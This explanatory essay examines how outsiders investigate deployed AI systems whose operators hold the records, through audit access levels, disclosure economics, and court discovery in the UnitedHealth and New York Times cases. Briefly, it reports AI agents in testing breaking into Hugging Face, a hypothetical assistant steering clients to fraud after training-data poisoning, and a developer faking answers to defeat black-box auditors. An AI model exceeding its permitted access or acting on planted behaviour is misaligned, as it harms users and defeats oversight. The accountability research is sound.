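# Learning how deployed AI behaves when the operator controls access to evidence

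## Why control of the records matters, and what has to be proved

Insurers use AI systems to predict how much care a patient needs, police forces use them to match faces, carmakers sell them to drive cars, and armies use them to help choose targets. Each run of such a system can leave a record of the input, the score or text it produced, the software version, and the name of the person who clicked "approve". Normally only the organisation that runs the system holds these records, so the people the system may have hurt, and the journalists, courts and researchers who take up their complaints, have to infer what it did from whatever other evidence they can find.

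The *operator* is the organization that runs an AI system in the real world and holds its records; it may have built the system or bought it. An *outsider* is anyone without the operator's permission to see those records. Whether someone is an outsider depends on the record in question, not on their profession. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked Tesla 21 questions about its new Cybercab, and Tesla answered. Rivers (2026) reported in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version of the answers contained no information.

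### A denied claim

In an invented case, an 81-year-old woman breaks her hip and moves from hospital to a nursing home for rehabilitation. Her insurer's model predicts from her age, diagnosis and living situation that she will need 17 days there. On day 17 the insurer stops paying. Its letter cites a medical reviewer's finding that further care is unnecessary, but does not mention the model. She goes home, falls on the stairs and returns to hospital.

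Her daughter suspects the software but has only the letter and her mother's medical chart. The insurer has the software's prediction, a record of how long the reviewer spent on the file, and the outcomes of every similar patient.

In a lawsuit that reached a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of using an algorithm named nH Predict to deny care to older patients. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) traces the history of the case.

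### Four claims

The daughter's suspicion combines four claims. *Harm* means that her mother fell after losing her rehabilitation, which the chart can prove. *Involvement* means that an AI system was in use when the insurer made its decision. *Contribution* means that the system's output helped cause the harm. *Pattern* means that the system does this regularly, at some rate.

Proving harm does not prove that the system was involved, and proving involvement does not prove that the system caused the harm. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deadly collisions in the United States in which a Tesla stood still in a live traffic lane with driver assistance engaged. The harm and the system's involvement are therefore public. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars stopped, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software or the driver stopped each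 car, or whether something else failed.

Contribution is even harder to prove when the software is a *decision-support system*, one that recommends or ranks options while a human formally decides. The daughter then has to prove that the insurer would have kept paying if the prediction had been different or absent. The reviewer may have read the chart and would have stopped payment on day 17 even without the prediction. Or managers may expect reviewers to stay close to the predicted date, which makes the signature a formality. The letter looks the same in both cases, so she can't use it to show whether the prediction mattered.

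Organisations whose AI systems are challenged often shift responsibility to the people who use them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 disputes over AI systems. UnitedHealth stressed that its tool only advises human decision-makers. After a faulty face match in Detroit led to a false accusation against a woman who was eight months pregnant, the police chief blamed "poor investigative work". Air Canada instead argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The paper concedes that blaming the human may sometimes be valid. Outsiders have no good way to tell when it is if they cannot see what happened between the AI's output and a person's approval of the decision.

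Proof that the model contributed to the outcome in the mother's case also would not establish a pattern, since any system that handles enough claims will get some wrong. Conversely, statistics might prove that the model shortens stays across thousands of patients without establishing whether it shortened hers.

### How operators restrict observation

Operators keep outsiders from seeing the records in several ways. Some of these are lawful, and some are sensible because logs can contain patients' data or details that would help an attacker.

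- Classification, along with looser forms of official secrecy. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the US government's framework for evaluating advanced models, a document withheld without any mention of formal classification.
- Trade secrecy. Idaho claimed this protection for the formula behind its budgets for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, in a dispute that Pi and colleagues trace over fourteen years.
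- Terms of service. Researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes, and NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government document, gives scraping data as an example of what can expose them to liability.
- Deletion and overwriting. A practitioner whom Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed described people making mass changes to data so that it met their targets, then reverting them after the audit.
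- Delay. In the summer of 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), the company promised a technical report but gave no date; it appeared about a month later.
- Selective release. The robotaxi company Cruise reported a collision to California regulators and at first left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian.
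- Records never made. The full text that a language model receives, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents, usually vanishes with the request unless someone logs it, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, point out.

A court or a leak can open sealed records years later, but only if the records were made. Operators can also hold records without knowing what is in them, so an early denial may be sincere but wrong. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened.

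### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines four kinds of access in terms that later work still uses. *Black-box access* means being able only to send inputs and see outputs. *White-box access* means being able to inspect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer), and to train it further. *Grey-box access* lies between the two. *Outside-the-box access* covers code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the findings of internal evaluations.

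Sources differ on where logs belong in this scheme. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists them under outside-the-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who write about investigations after an incident, class them as grey-box, because a company that deploys someone else's model typically holds the logs and prompts but not the weights. For an outsider, the labels matter less than what each kind of material can prove. Only logs and documents can show what a model did on a given day, though its internals help explain what it is capable of and why.

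Casper and colleagues argued that black-box tests miss rare failures, cannot separate a model from the filters around it, and let a developer who knows the test questions cheat. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, have since found that how much these limits matter depends on the task. In one experiment they trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into yes or no, and had a simulated auditor estimate how much each one's average predictions differed between two groups. When the auditor had enough computing capacity, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This fits NTIA's 2024 suggestion that inputs and outputs may be enough to answer a question about discrimination.

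The result was very different in a second experiment, where a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to another input. An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no answers detected this no better than chance, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power they used, and improved only when they could see further inside the model. The models were tiny, with five input features each, and Goyal and colleagues chose the false answers to be hard to spot, so the exact figures will not transfer to an insurer's software. The reason for the result still applies, though, because nothing in a bare "deny" ties it to the patient whose details went in. If the insurer let the daughter's lawyer send test cases to "the model", the lawyer would have to trust that the program answering was the one that had scored her mother.

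Invited examiners also face limits. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation of the Hugging Face breach was carried out by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly endorsed editorial independence for outside evaluators, but unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) say both companies have privately sought significant control over what evaluators publish.

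### Why a laboratory test is not a record of use

Even if the lawyer obtained the insurer's model, including its weights, running it would not reveal what happened on day 17. The insurer may have updated the model since then. The outcome also depended on the data feed, the cut-off above which a case goes to a reviewer, and the instructions to staff. Some models give different answers to the same input. Test cases are also guesses at what real cases look like, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that users and external researchers often see behaviour that may not emerge in controlled tests.

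Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing proof *model version attestation*, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact version, configuration and context that produced it. Without it, an outsider who tests a model is only assuming that it is the one that caused the harm.

In one imagined incident, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product, and the firm, the model's supplier and a regulator each have different evidence. The firm has logs and prompts. It can confirm that its policy checks ran, and that a suspicious document in the assistant's database does not reproduce the behaviour on its own. The supplier has the weights and training data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The regulator has only the outputs. It can demonstrate the harmful behaviour on a stand-in model but cannot identify the cause, and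 it then learns that the supplier has already updated the original. The party furthest from the people who first notice the harm thus tends to hold the most durable evidence, and often the best evidence of cause.

### What operators choose to write down

Even full access to the logs would leave some questions open, because operators decide what goes into them. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish records *from* a system, which describe how it ran, from records *about* it, such as risk assessments, test results and training manuals. The second kind often describes what should happen. For example, an insurer's manual may require reviewers to read every chart in full, but that isn't evidence that anyone read a particular chart.

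They argue that record-keeping reshapes the work it records. Someone decides which units of activity count, and staff then adjust their work to what is counted. Of the 100 practitioners they surveyed in 21 countries, 88 per cent reported that people inside the organisation define what it records. The most common purpose was to monitor or improve performance (74 per cent), which is a different purpose from letting an outsider reconstruct a disputed decision. Twenty-three said that employees had pushed back against the record-keeping or evaded it. These are self-reports from an online panel, mostly from people with five years' experience or less, so the percentages are weak evidence about insurers or armies in particular. They still make it unsafe to treat a log as a neutral transcript. If the insurer's log has a field for "reviewer approved" and none for "reviewer opened the chart", it will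 look like evidence of human judgement whether or not there was any.

### Reasoning from partial evidence

With the records out of reach, outsiders work from clues, and a clue is worth as much as it separates one explanation from another. The *likelihood ratio* measures this: how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The *base rate* is how common the thing is before anyone considers the evidence in hand. The two combine by multiplication:

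odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose that insurers like this one use a model in 20 per cent of denials, so the odds that one was involved start at 1 to 4. Suppose also that the stock sentence about "expected recovery time" in the mother's letter appears in 60 per cent of letters when a model was used and in 10 per cent when none was. The likelihood ratio is 60/10 = 6, so the odds become 6 to 4 and the probability of involvement rises from 20 to 60 per cent. With a base rate of 2 per cent, the same sentence would raise the probability to only about 11 per cent.

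A second, independent clue of equal strength would raise the probability from 60 per cent to 90. Another letter from the same template would add almost nothing. The hardest number for the daughter to find is the 10 per cent, which is how often that sentence appears when no model was involved, but the insurer could count it in an afternoon.

*Selection bias* is error that arises because the cases one sees differ systematically from those one does not. Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that more than 90 per cent of claim denials were reversed when patients appealed (Zachary, 2026, *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*). In September 2026, Potter found this circulating on social media as a claim that the AI had "a 90% error rate". But people who appeal are not a random sample, and they probably have stronger cases or more persistent relatives. For example, if patients appealed 100 of 10,000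 denials and won 90, and every reversal counts as a wrong denial, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.9 per cent, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 99.9 per cent, if none was. The reversal rate alone cannot narrow that range or separate the model's errors from the reviewers'.

A *confounder* is another change that could produce the effect attributed to the AI system. If denials jump in the year the insurer both installs its model and gives reviewers new cost targets, the daughter cannot tell from the jump alone which change caused it.

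The *denominator* is the total number of uses, decisions or people by which harms are divided to give a rate. NHTSA (2026) opened a file on 9 October after a petitioner alleged, with links to three videos, that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA put the fleet at roughly 1,000 vehicles, but working out how often they speed requires the number of trips through school zones, and Tesla holds the trip counts. Without those counts, the videos could reflect three speeding cars in fifty passes through a school zone, which would be alarming, or three in fifty thousand, which might compare well with human drivers.

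## What can be concluded when evidence is withheld

Outsiders often conclude that an operator's figures are bad when it refuses to publish them. Economists have worked out when that inference is sound, and courts have rules about when they will draw it. In both cases, much depends on how often an operator with good figures would also refuse.

### Why silence can amount to an admission

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic argument in 1981, for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. It also applies to operators. Suppose five insurers use models that wrongly cut off 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per cent of patients. Each has an audited figure, which it can publish or withhold but cannot falsify. Publishing is free. Outsiders know that the figures exist and what range they cover, but not which figure belongs to which insurer.

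1. If all five stay silent, outsiders can only assume the average, 3 per cent, for each of them.
2. The insurers at 1 and 2 per cent would look better by publishing, so they publish.
3. The silent three now average 4 per cent. The insurer at 3 per cent publishes, because silence would make it look worse than it is.
4. The remaining two average 4.5 per cent, so the insurer at 4 per cent publishes as well.
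5. Only the insurer at 5 per cent is left, and its silence reveals its figure as surely as publishing would.

Economists call this *unravelling*. It requires only that outsiders are sceptical and that insurers care what outsiders think, so it can happen without a court or regulator. Real insurers fight over such records in court instead of publishing them, so at least one of the assumptions must fail in practice.

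### Why it often does not

In 1985 Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, dropped the assumption that outsiders know the evidence exists. Suppose there are now 100 insurers, and half of them never measured their wrongful denials and cannot prove that they didn't. Of the 50 that did, 10 have each of the five rates. If the insurers at 4 and 5 per cent stay silent, outsiders cannot tell them apart from the 50 that never checked. Assuming those 50 average 3 per cent, the 70 silent insurers together average about 3.4 per cent. An insurer at 3 per cent still gains by publishing, but those at 4 and 5 per cent do better by staying silent, so the unravelling stops there and outsiders judge the worst insurers to be only slightly worse than average.

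If only 5 of the 100 had failed to measure, just the insurers at 5 per cent would withhold their figures, and outsiders would estimate the silent group's average at about 4.6 per cent. Outsiders can therefore infer more from an operator's silence when they know that it has a record. A duty to keep logs or report incidents helps in this way even before anyone reads the logs. Without such a duty, an operator that expects bad results may be better off not measuring at all.

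Releasing records also usually has drawbacks, even for an innocent operator, and many organisations keep everything confidential out of habit. Suppose 100 operators are accused of similar failures and 20 of them are guilty. If guilty operators withhold their records 90 per cent of the time and innocent ones 60 per cent, then 18 guilty and 48 innocent operators withhold. Knowing only that an operator has withheld its records would therefore raise the probability that it is guilty from 20 per cent to 18 in 66, or about 27 per cent.

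If a court has ordered release and only 5 per cent of innocent operators defy it, 4 innocent operators withhold evidence alongside the 18 guilty ones. The probability that an operator who withholds is guilty then rises to about 82 per cent. The order would probably make some guilty operators comply too. If only half of the guilty operators defied it, the probability would be 10 in 14, or about 71 per cent.

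Most secrecy that outsiders meet is closer to the 27 per cent case. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but militaries classify inquiries for many reasons besides guilt. Withholding is stronger evidence when it breaks with past practice. If an operator has published a safety figure every quarter and stops after an accident, its usual secrecy cannot be the explanation. The strength of the evidence also depends on what the withheld record could have shown. An insurer's refusal to hand over its source code is weak evidence about whether its reviewers read the charts.

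### Selective release

Operators often publish some figures and withhold others. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. No outsider could have calculated either percentage, because doing so requires both the conversations and the total number of users.

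The figures are good evidence that many users were in distress. They are weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to that distress, because people already in crisis may turn to a chatbot for help, and a single estimate cannot show whether the problem was growing. OpenAI also chose a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, defined the desired responses, and reported that its updated model responded as desired in 91 per cent of them, up from 77 per cent for the previous version.

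Even an accurate figure can mislead if the operator chose it from many. Suppose a company tests a new model on ten independent measures, and the model is no better than the old one. If each measure has a 5 per cent chance of showing a convincing improvement by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The company can then publish only that measure without saying anything false. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, but outsiders could not check because they did not know how many measures it had computed, which is Dye's problem again. An operator can reduce this problem by announcing its measures in advance or by letting someone else draw the sample.

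### No access without proof, no proof without access

A lawsuit can in principle force an operator to disclose records. In the United States this happens through *discovery*, the pre-trial process in which each side obtains documents and testimony from the other. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe how disputes about automated systems stall at this stage. The operator objects that the claimant has not shown why the records are necessary, but the claimant cannot show this without seeing some of them.

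A clear example is TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. Defendants sought its source code in 24 proceedings, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. In *Chubbs*, a 2015 California case, the judges thought patents and published articles explained the method well enough. But many possible programs fit the same description, and an error may lie in how one of them sets thresholds or handles data.

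By contrast, a New Jersey court gave the defendant access to TrueAllele's code in *State v. Pickett* (2021). The court noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered as proof of its reliability. The defence could also point to FST, a similar program whose code another court had ordered disclosed in 2016. Reviewers found that FST discarded some weakly informative genetic data, which could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Its documentation did not mention this. The defendant in *Pickett* got access partly because of that earlier disclosure. Most claimants in AI litigation will have no similar disclosure to cite, although one DNA product is a narrow basis for judging such litigation in general.

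Operators can also argue that the software is irrelevant. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a visa applicant challenged a refusal made using Chinook, a tool that condenses applications into spreadsheet rows and offers standard reasons for refusal. The government described Chinook as an interface, and the court accepted that the officer had decided freely. It therefore found the officer's working notes irrelevant, though they might have shown how the tool shaped the decision. The spreadsheets no longer existed because the department deleted them daily.

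Cen and colleagues list seven things that operators typically have and claimants lack: the model, the data, the documentation, the logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. The last three get less attention, but a claimant who wins access to a model can learn very little from it without an engineer and computers to test it. They also point out that one kind of access can often replace another. Good documentation and enough test queries may answer a question that would otherwise require the source code.

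They propose that judges settle access disputes in three steps.

1. Compare what each side has. The request fails if the claimant could already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the operator has.
2. Weigh the benefit of the requested access against its risk to the operator. Then do the same for the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim. The request passes if its ratio of benefit to risk is at least as high as the minimum's.
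3. Let the operator propose a substitute, such as supervised testing. It must be equally useful for what the claimant wants to prove, and it must not lower the ratio.

In the invented case of the 81-year-old woman, suppose the minimum is the right to run test cases. Suppose also that this right is worth $100,000 to her daughter and carries a $50,000 risk for the insurer, a ratio of 2. A request for staff targets and review times is worth $150,000 and carries a $30,000 risk, so its ratio is 5 and it passes. A request for the source code is worth $200,000 and carries a $400,000 risk, so its ratio is 0.5 and it fails.

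The test's weakness is that such numbers would be hard to obtain. Cen and colleagues measure benefit by what the claimant would have to spend to achieve the same access alone. That makes sense for a model or a dataset, which money can replace, but re-creating an internal memo has no market price. Step 1 also brings back some of the circularity, because the judge has to guess whether records the claimant has never seen would prove the claim. The test does prevent an operator from ending the argument by invoking trade secrets. The judge weighs secrecy as a risk, and an operator that finds disclosure intolerable may offer to accept an adverse inference instead.

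### UnitedHealth and the promise of a physician

*Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, the Minnesota case about nH Predict, shows how much can depend on the legal claim. Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to Potter, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but kept the breach of contract claim. UnitedHealth's coverage documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

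The plaintiffs therefore have to prove that nH Predict took the physicians' place, not that it is inaccurate, and the best evidence for that is likely to be in memos and staff targets. One such target is already public. Potter reports that naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the tool, aimed in 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. This makes it harder to believe that humans judged cases independently, although Lokken's own rehabilitation came a year before that target.

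In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota granted the plaintiffs much of the discovery they sought (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth must produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians, on the savings the company expected, on reviews by its internal AI board, and on the pay, evaluation and discipline of the staff who recommend care. It does not have to produce the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the tool, which the court considered irrelevant to whether the company broke a promise. Auditors would call this outside-the-box access without white-box access, and it was probably the more useful of the two for this claim.

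The circular demand did defeat one request, for policies from two other kinds of facility: long-term acute care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation centres. UnitedHealth submitted a sworn statement that nobody uses nH Predict there, and the court refused the request because the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary.

Outside evidence helped the plaintiffs gain access to older UnitedHealth records. The company wanted to exclude documents from before July 2019, when it says it began using the nH Predict tool. The court ordered it to produce documents back to January 2017, citing a US Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it adopted naviHealth and nH Predict. That finding could not prove that the software caused the increase, because other factors may have contributed, but the plaintiffs only had to show that the older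 documents were relevant.

This process has been slow. *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* (Hilton) describes a 30-day extension for handing over tens of thousands of documents. In August, the plaintiffs alleged in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2026) that UnitedHealth was refusing to hand over its pricing bids to Medicare unless they accepted a new defence. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for asking the court to treat the case as a class action. Under that order, the case should be ready for trial by December 2027, four years after it began.

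### The ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations followed. They want to know how much of their journalism went into the training data and how often ChatGPT reproduces it. The second question concerns a pattern across many conversations, which can be found in ChatGPT's logs.

In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted, as the law firm Duane Morris recounts in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. In October, the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to save new logs.

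OpenAI then offered to run a search itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused and ordered it to produce 20 million anonymised conversations, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Someone who receives only the matching conversations cannot estimate a rate from them, because they don't show how many conversations were searched or what the search missed.

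According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. If none of the 20 million sampled conversations contained a copied article, the true rate would very probably be below 3 in 20 million, or about 1 in 6.7 million.

That holds only for the pool the sample came from. At some point OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reciting protected text, so later logs would understate how often it used to copy such text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before the filter.

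In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI. The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that it deleted or compressed billions of conversations, some after the order to preserve them, and replaced millions of the logs they had requested for the sample. They also accuse it of hiding its ability to search its data. OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently, and in May 2025 that it had no mechanism for searching its logs for specific content. The plaintiffs say that an OpenAI witness contradicted this under oath in April 2026, though the public version of their motion blacks out the key testimony. If they are right, OpenAI benefited for two years from the uncertainty that Dye described, because the court did not know what evidence the company could produce. OpenAI has described its limits on sharing logs as a protection for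 users' privacy, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*.

Some of the compelled records have since become public. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes messages in which the head of ChatGPT wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from "largely substitutive" AI products. These messages are strong evidence of what a senior executive believed about the market, but they don't show how often ChatGPT copies an article. In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

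### Operators' reasons, and the replies

Privacy is the most sympathetic reason for withholding logs, since millions of ChatGPT's users never expected a newspaper's lawyers to read their conversations. Wang answered that OpenAI would remove identifying details and that a protective order would restrict who could see the rest, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). But the News Plaintiffs complain that OpenAI removed so much that the logs became unusable.

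Wang also ruled against access when OpenAI and Microsoft asked for the logs of an AI tool that the Times uses internally. She found the logs irrelevant to the dispute, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times' AI Tool Logs* (2025) reports.

Trade secrets and security are good reasons not to publish evidence on the internet, but weaker reasons not to show it to a few experts who are bound to secrecy and work in a room the operator controls. OpenAI set up such an arrangement, known as the sandbox, for its training data. Cen and colleagues recount that the search results on one machine disappeared after the Times had spent more than 150 hours on the work. The Times blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the plaintiffs had used the machine. Whoever was at fault, outsiders who work on the operator's equipment depend on the operator to keep their work safe.

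The amount of work a request requires can also be a legitimate objection. After the sandbox failed, the plaintiffs sent OpenAI, by its own count, nearly 500 million separate statements to admit or deny. Nobody could answer that many one at a time. The two sides ended up using automatic matching by web address and by six-word sequences. This takes less work, but it can miss paraphrases and articles that other sites republished without the original address.

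### Rules that shift the burden

When records are permanently missing, a court can draw an *adverse inference*, a conclusion against the party that withheld or destroyed them. US federal rules restrict this for lost electronic data. If a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the data and the loss hurt the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the harm. But the judge may tell a jury to presume that the data were unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. A likely reason is that innocent companies often delete logs, so deletion alone is weak evidence of what the logs contained. Deletion intended to keep logs from a court is stronger evidence, because few innocent companies do that.

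The News Plaintiffs ask the court to find that the logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" copying, and to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise. Such a finding would bind OpenAI in the lawsuit, but researchers could not use it to estimate how often ChatGPT copied anything, because the court would impose it as a sanction for misconduct without measuring the copying.

*Res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself. Traditionally, the accident must be of a kind that seldom happens without negligence, and its cause must have been under the defendant's control. The standard example is a barrel of flour that fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by in Victorian England. Cen and colleagues, in an earlier draft of their paper, describe the doctrine as a way to ease the burden of proof when direct evidence is unavailable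 and the defendant is better placed to explain what happened. A driverless taxi that hits a parked lorry in clear weather might qualify. The argument is harder to make for the two Teslas that stopped in live traffic, because each had a driver who shared control. It has almost no chance of succeeding for the woman who fell on the stairs, because patients also fall when the decision to send them home was careful and correct.

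The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive takes a similar approach. It treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person who shows that their claim is plausible may ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

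This makes the demand much less circular, because the claimant needs only a plausible case to get the records, and refusing to disclose them has legal consequences. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, and applies mainly to those who make and supply products. A European patient whose insurer used a model bought from a supplier to stop paying for care would usually have to rely on other law. The European Commission proposed a companion law that would have applied to users of high-risk AI systems, but withdrew it in 2025.

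Regulators can demand records without first proving a case. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The agency ordinarily keeps such material confidential while it investigates, so for now users know about the request but not what is in the documents.

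## Testimony from affected people and medical examination

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided a compound in the Syrian village of Barisha, where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, was hiding. A few hundred metres away, US aircraft fired on a van carrying three men. The strike killed two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right hand.

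Barakat described the attack in NPR's *Syrians Say U.S. Helicopter Fire Killed Civilians During The Raid On Baghdadi* (2019). The cousins were driving him home when helicopters hit the van. The men ran out, and he was holding one of his wounded friends when a second strike tore off his hand. He said the van carried no weapons. A US defence official replied that, according to initial reports, the van had fired on the helicopters.

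The military later decided that the claim of civilian harm was not credible. NPR, an American broadcaster, sued for the file, and *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (NPR, 2023) describes the redacted copy it obtained. In a 2020 email, an official acknowledged that nobody had fired from the van. The Pentagon mainly argued that the men had ignored warning shots, but the shots landed 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, so even at 15 miles per hour the driver had only two or three seconds to react. As far as NPR could tell, nobody from the Pentagon had contacted Barakat. The Pentagon had begun a second review by the time NPR (2024) was published, but never released the results.

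The public learned of a possible role for AI only in 2026, when the journalist Katrina Manson published a book about Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses AI to find people and vehicles in drone footage and other surveillance. Drawing on the book, Shabibi (2026) writes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that as Barakat's van drove through Barisha, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

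### What Barakat could and could not know

Barakat's testimony is strong evidence of harm, and his injuries, the autopsies and a video of the scene support it. The three men were also probably civilians. Seven relatives told NPR that the cousins ran a van service and had no connection to any armed group. The Zomia Center, a nonprofit that represents victims of military strikes, has receipts showing that Barakat took olives to a press in the days before. Against this, the Pentagon offered only the troops' split-second judgement. One of its analysts had recommended a top-secret annex setting out the intelligence on the men, but Central Command later found no record that anyone wrote it.

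He saw and heard only the attack, so he could not say whether AI was involved. The evidence that it was comes from Manson's book, which rests on hundreds of interviews. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, praises the book's neutrality but adds that readers might wonder whether Manson's sources sometimes gave her a curated view. That is a reason for some caution about a story in which the software detected what people missed. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, also published Shabibi's article, under the title *Maven's dawn*, so the two versions count as one source.

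If Manson's account is right, the software contributed to the attack at least by drawing attention to the van. It is harder to say whether the men would have survived without it. The van was heading towards American troops, and according to the Pentagon's file the troops watched it drive 165 metres down the road before an aircraft fired the warning shots. They might have noticed it moments later anyway. Someone also had to decide that the van was hostile. Manson explains in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that Maven's early software marked objects in video, frame by frame. A box around a vehicle does not identify the people inside or their intentions. One strike could not establish a pattern even if every detail were public.

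### Taking and testing an account

Witnesses to this kind of harm usually know what happened to them, when and where it happened, and what officials told them, which is easy to neglect. In the invented case of the 81-year-old woman, if an employee of the insurer told her daughter on the phone that "the system only gave her 17 days", that would be evidence that the system was involved, which the letter does not provide. The daughter should write down the exact words, the time and the employee's name before she discusses the call with anyone.

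The standard advice to interviewers is to begin with open questions, such as "What happened that evening?", and let the witness finish before asking about details. The United Nations' *Istanbul Protocol* (2022), a manual for investigating torture, recommends this approach. Leading questions can change what people remember. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident, then asked some how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other and others how fast they were going when they "smashed into" each other. A week later, 16 of the 50 students who had heard "smashed" recalled broken glass that wasn't in the film, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit". Asking a survivor "When did the AI pick you out?" could similarly add an AI to the survivor's memory of what happened.

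Early recording leaves less time for this to happen. NPR spoke to the mother of one of the dead men three days after the strike, and a relative supplied a phone video that he said was filmed shortly after the attack.

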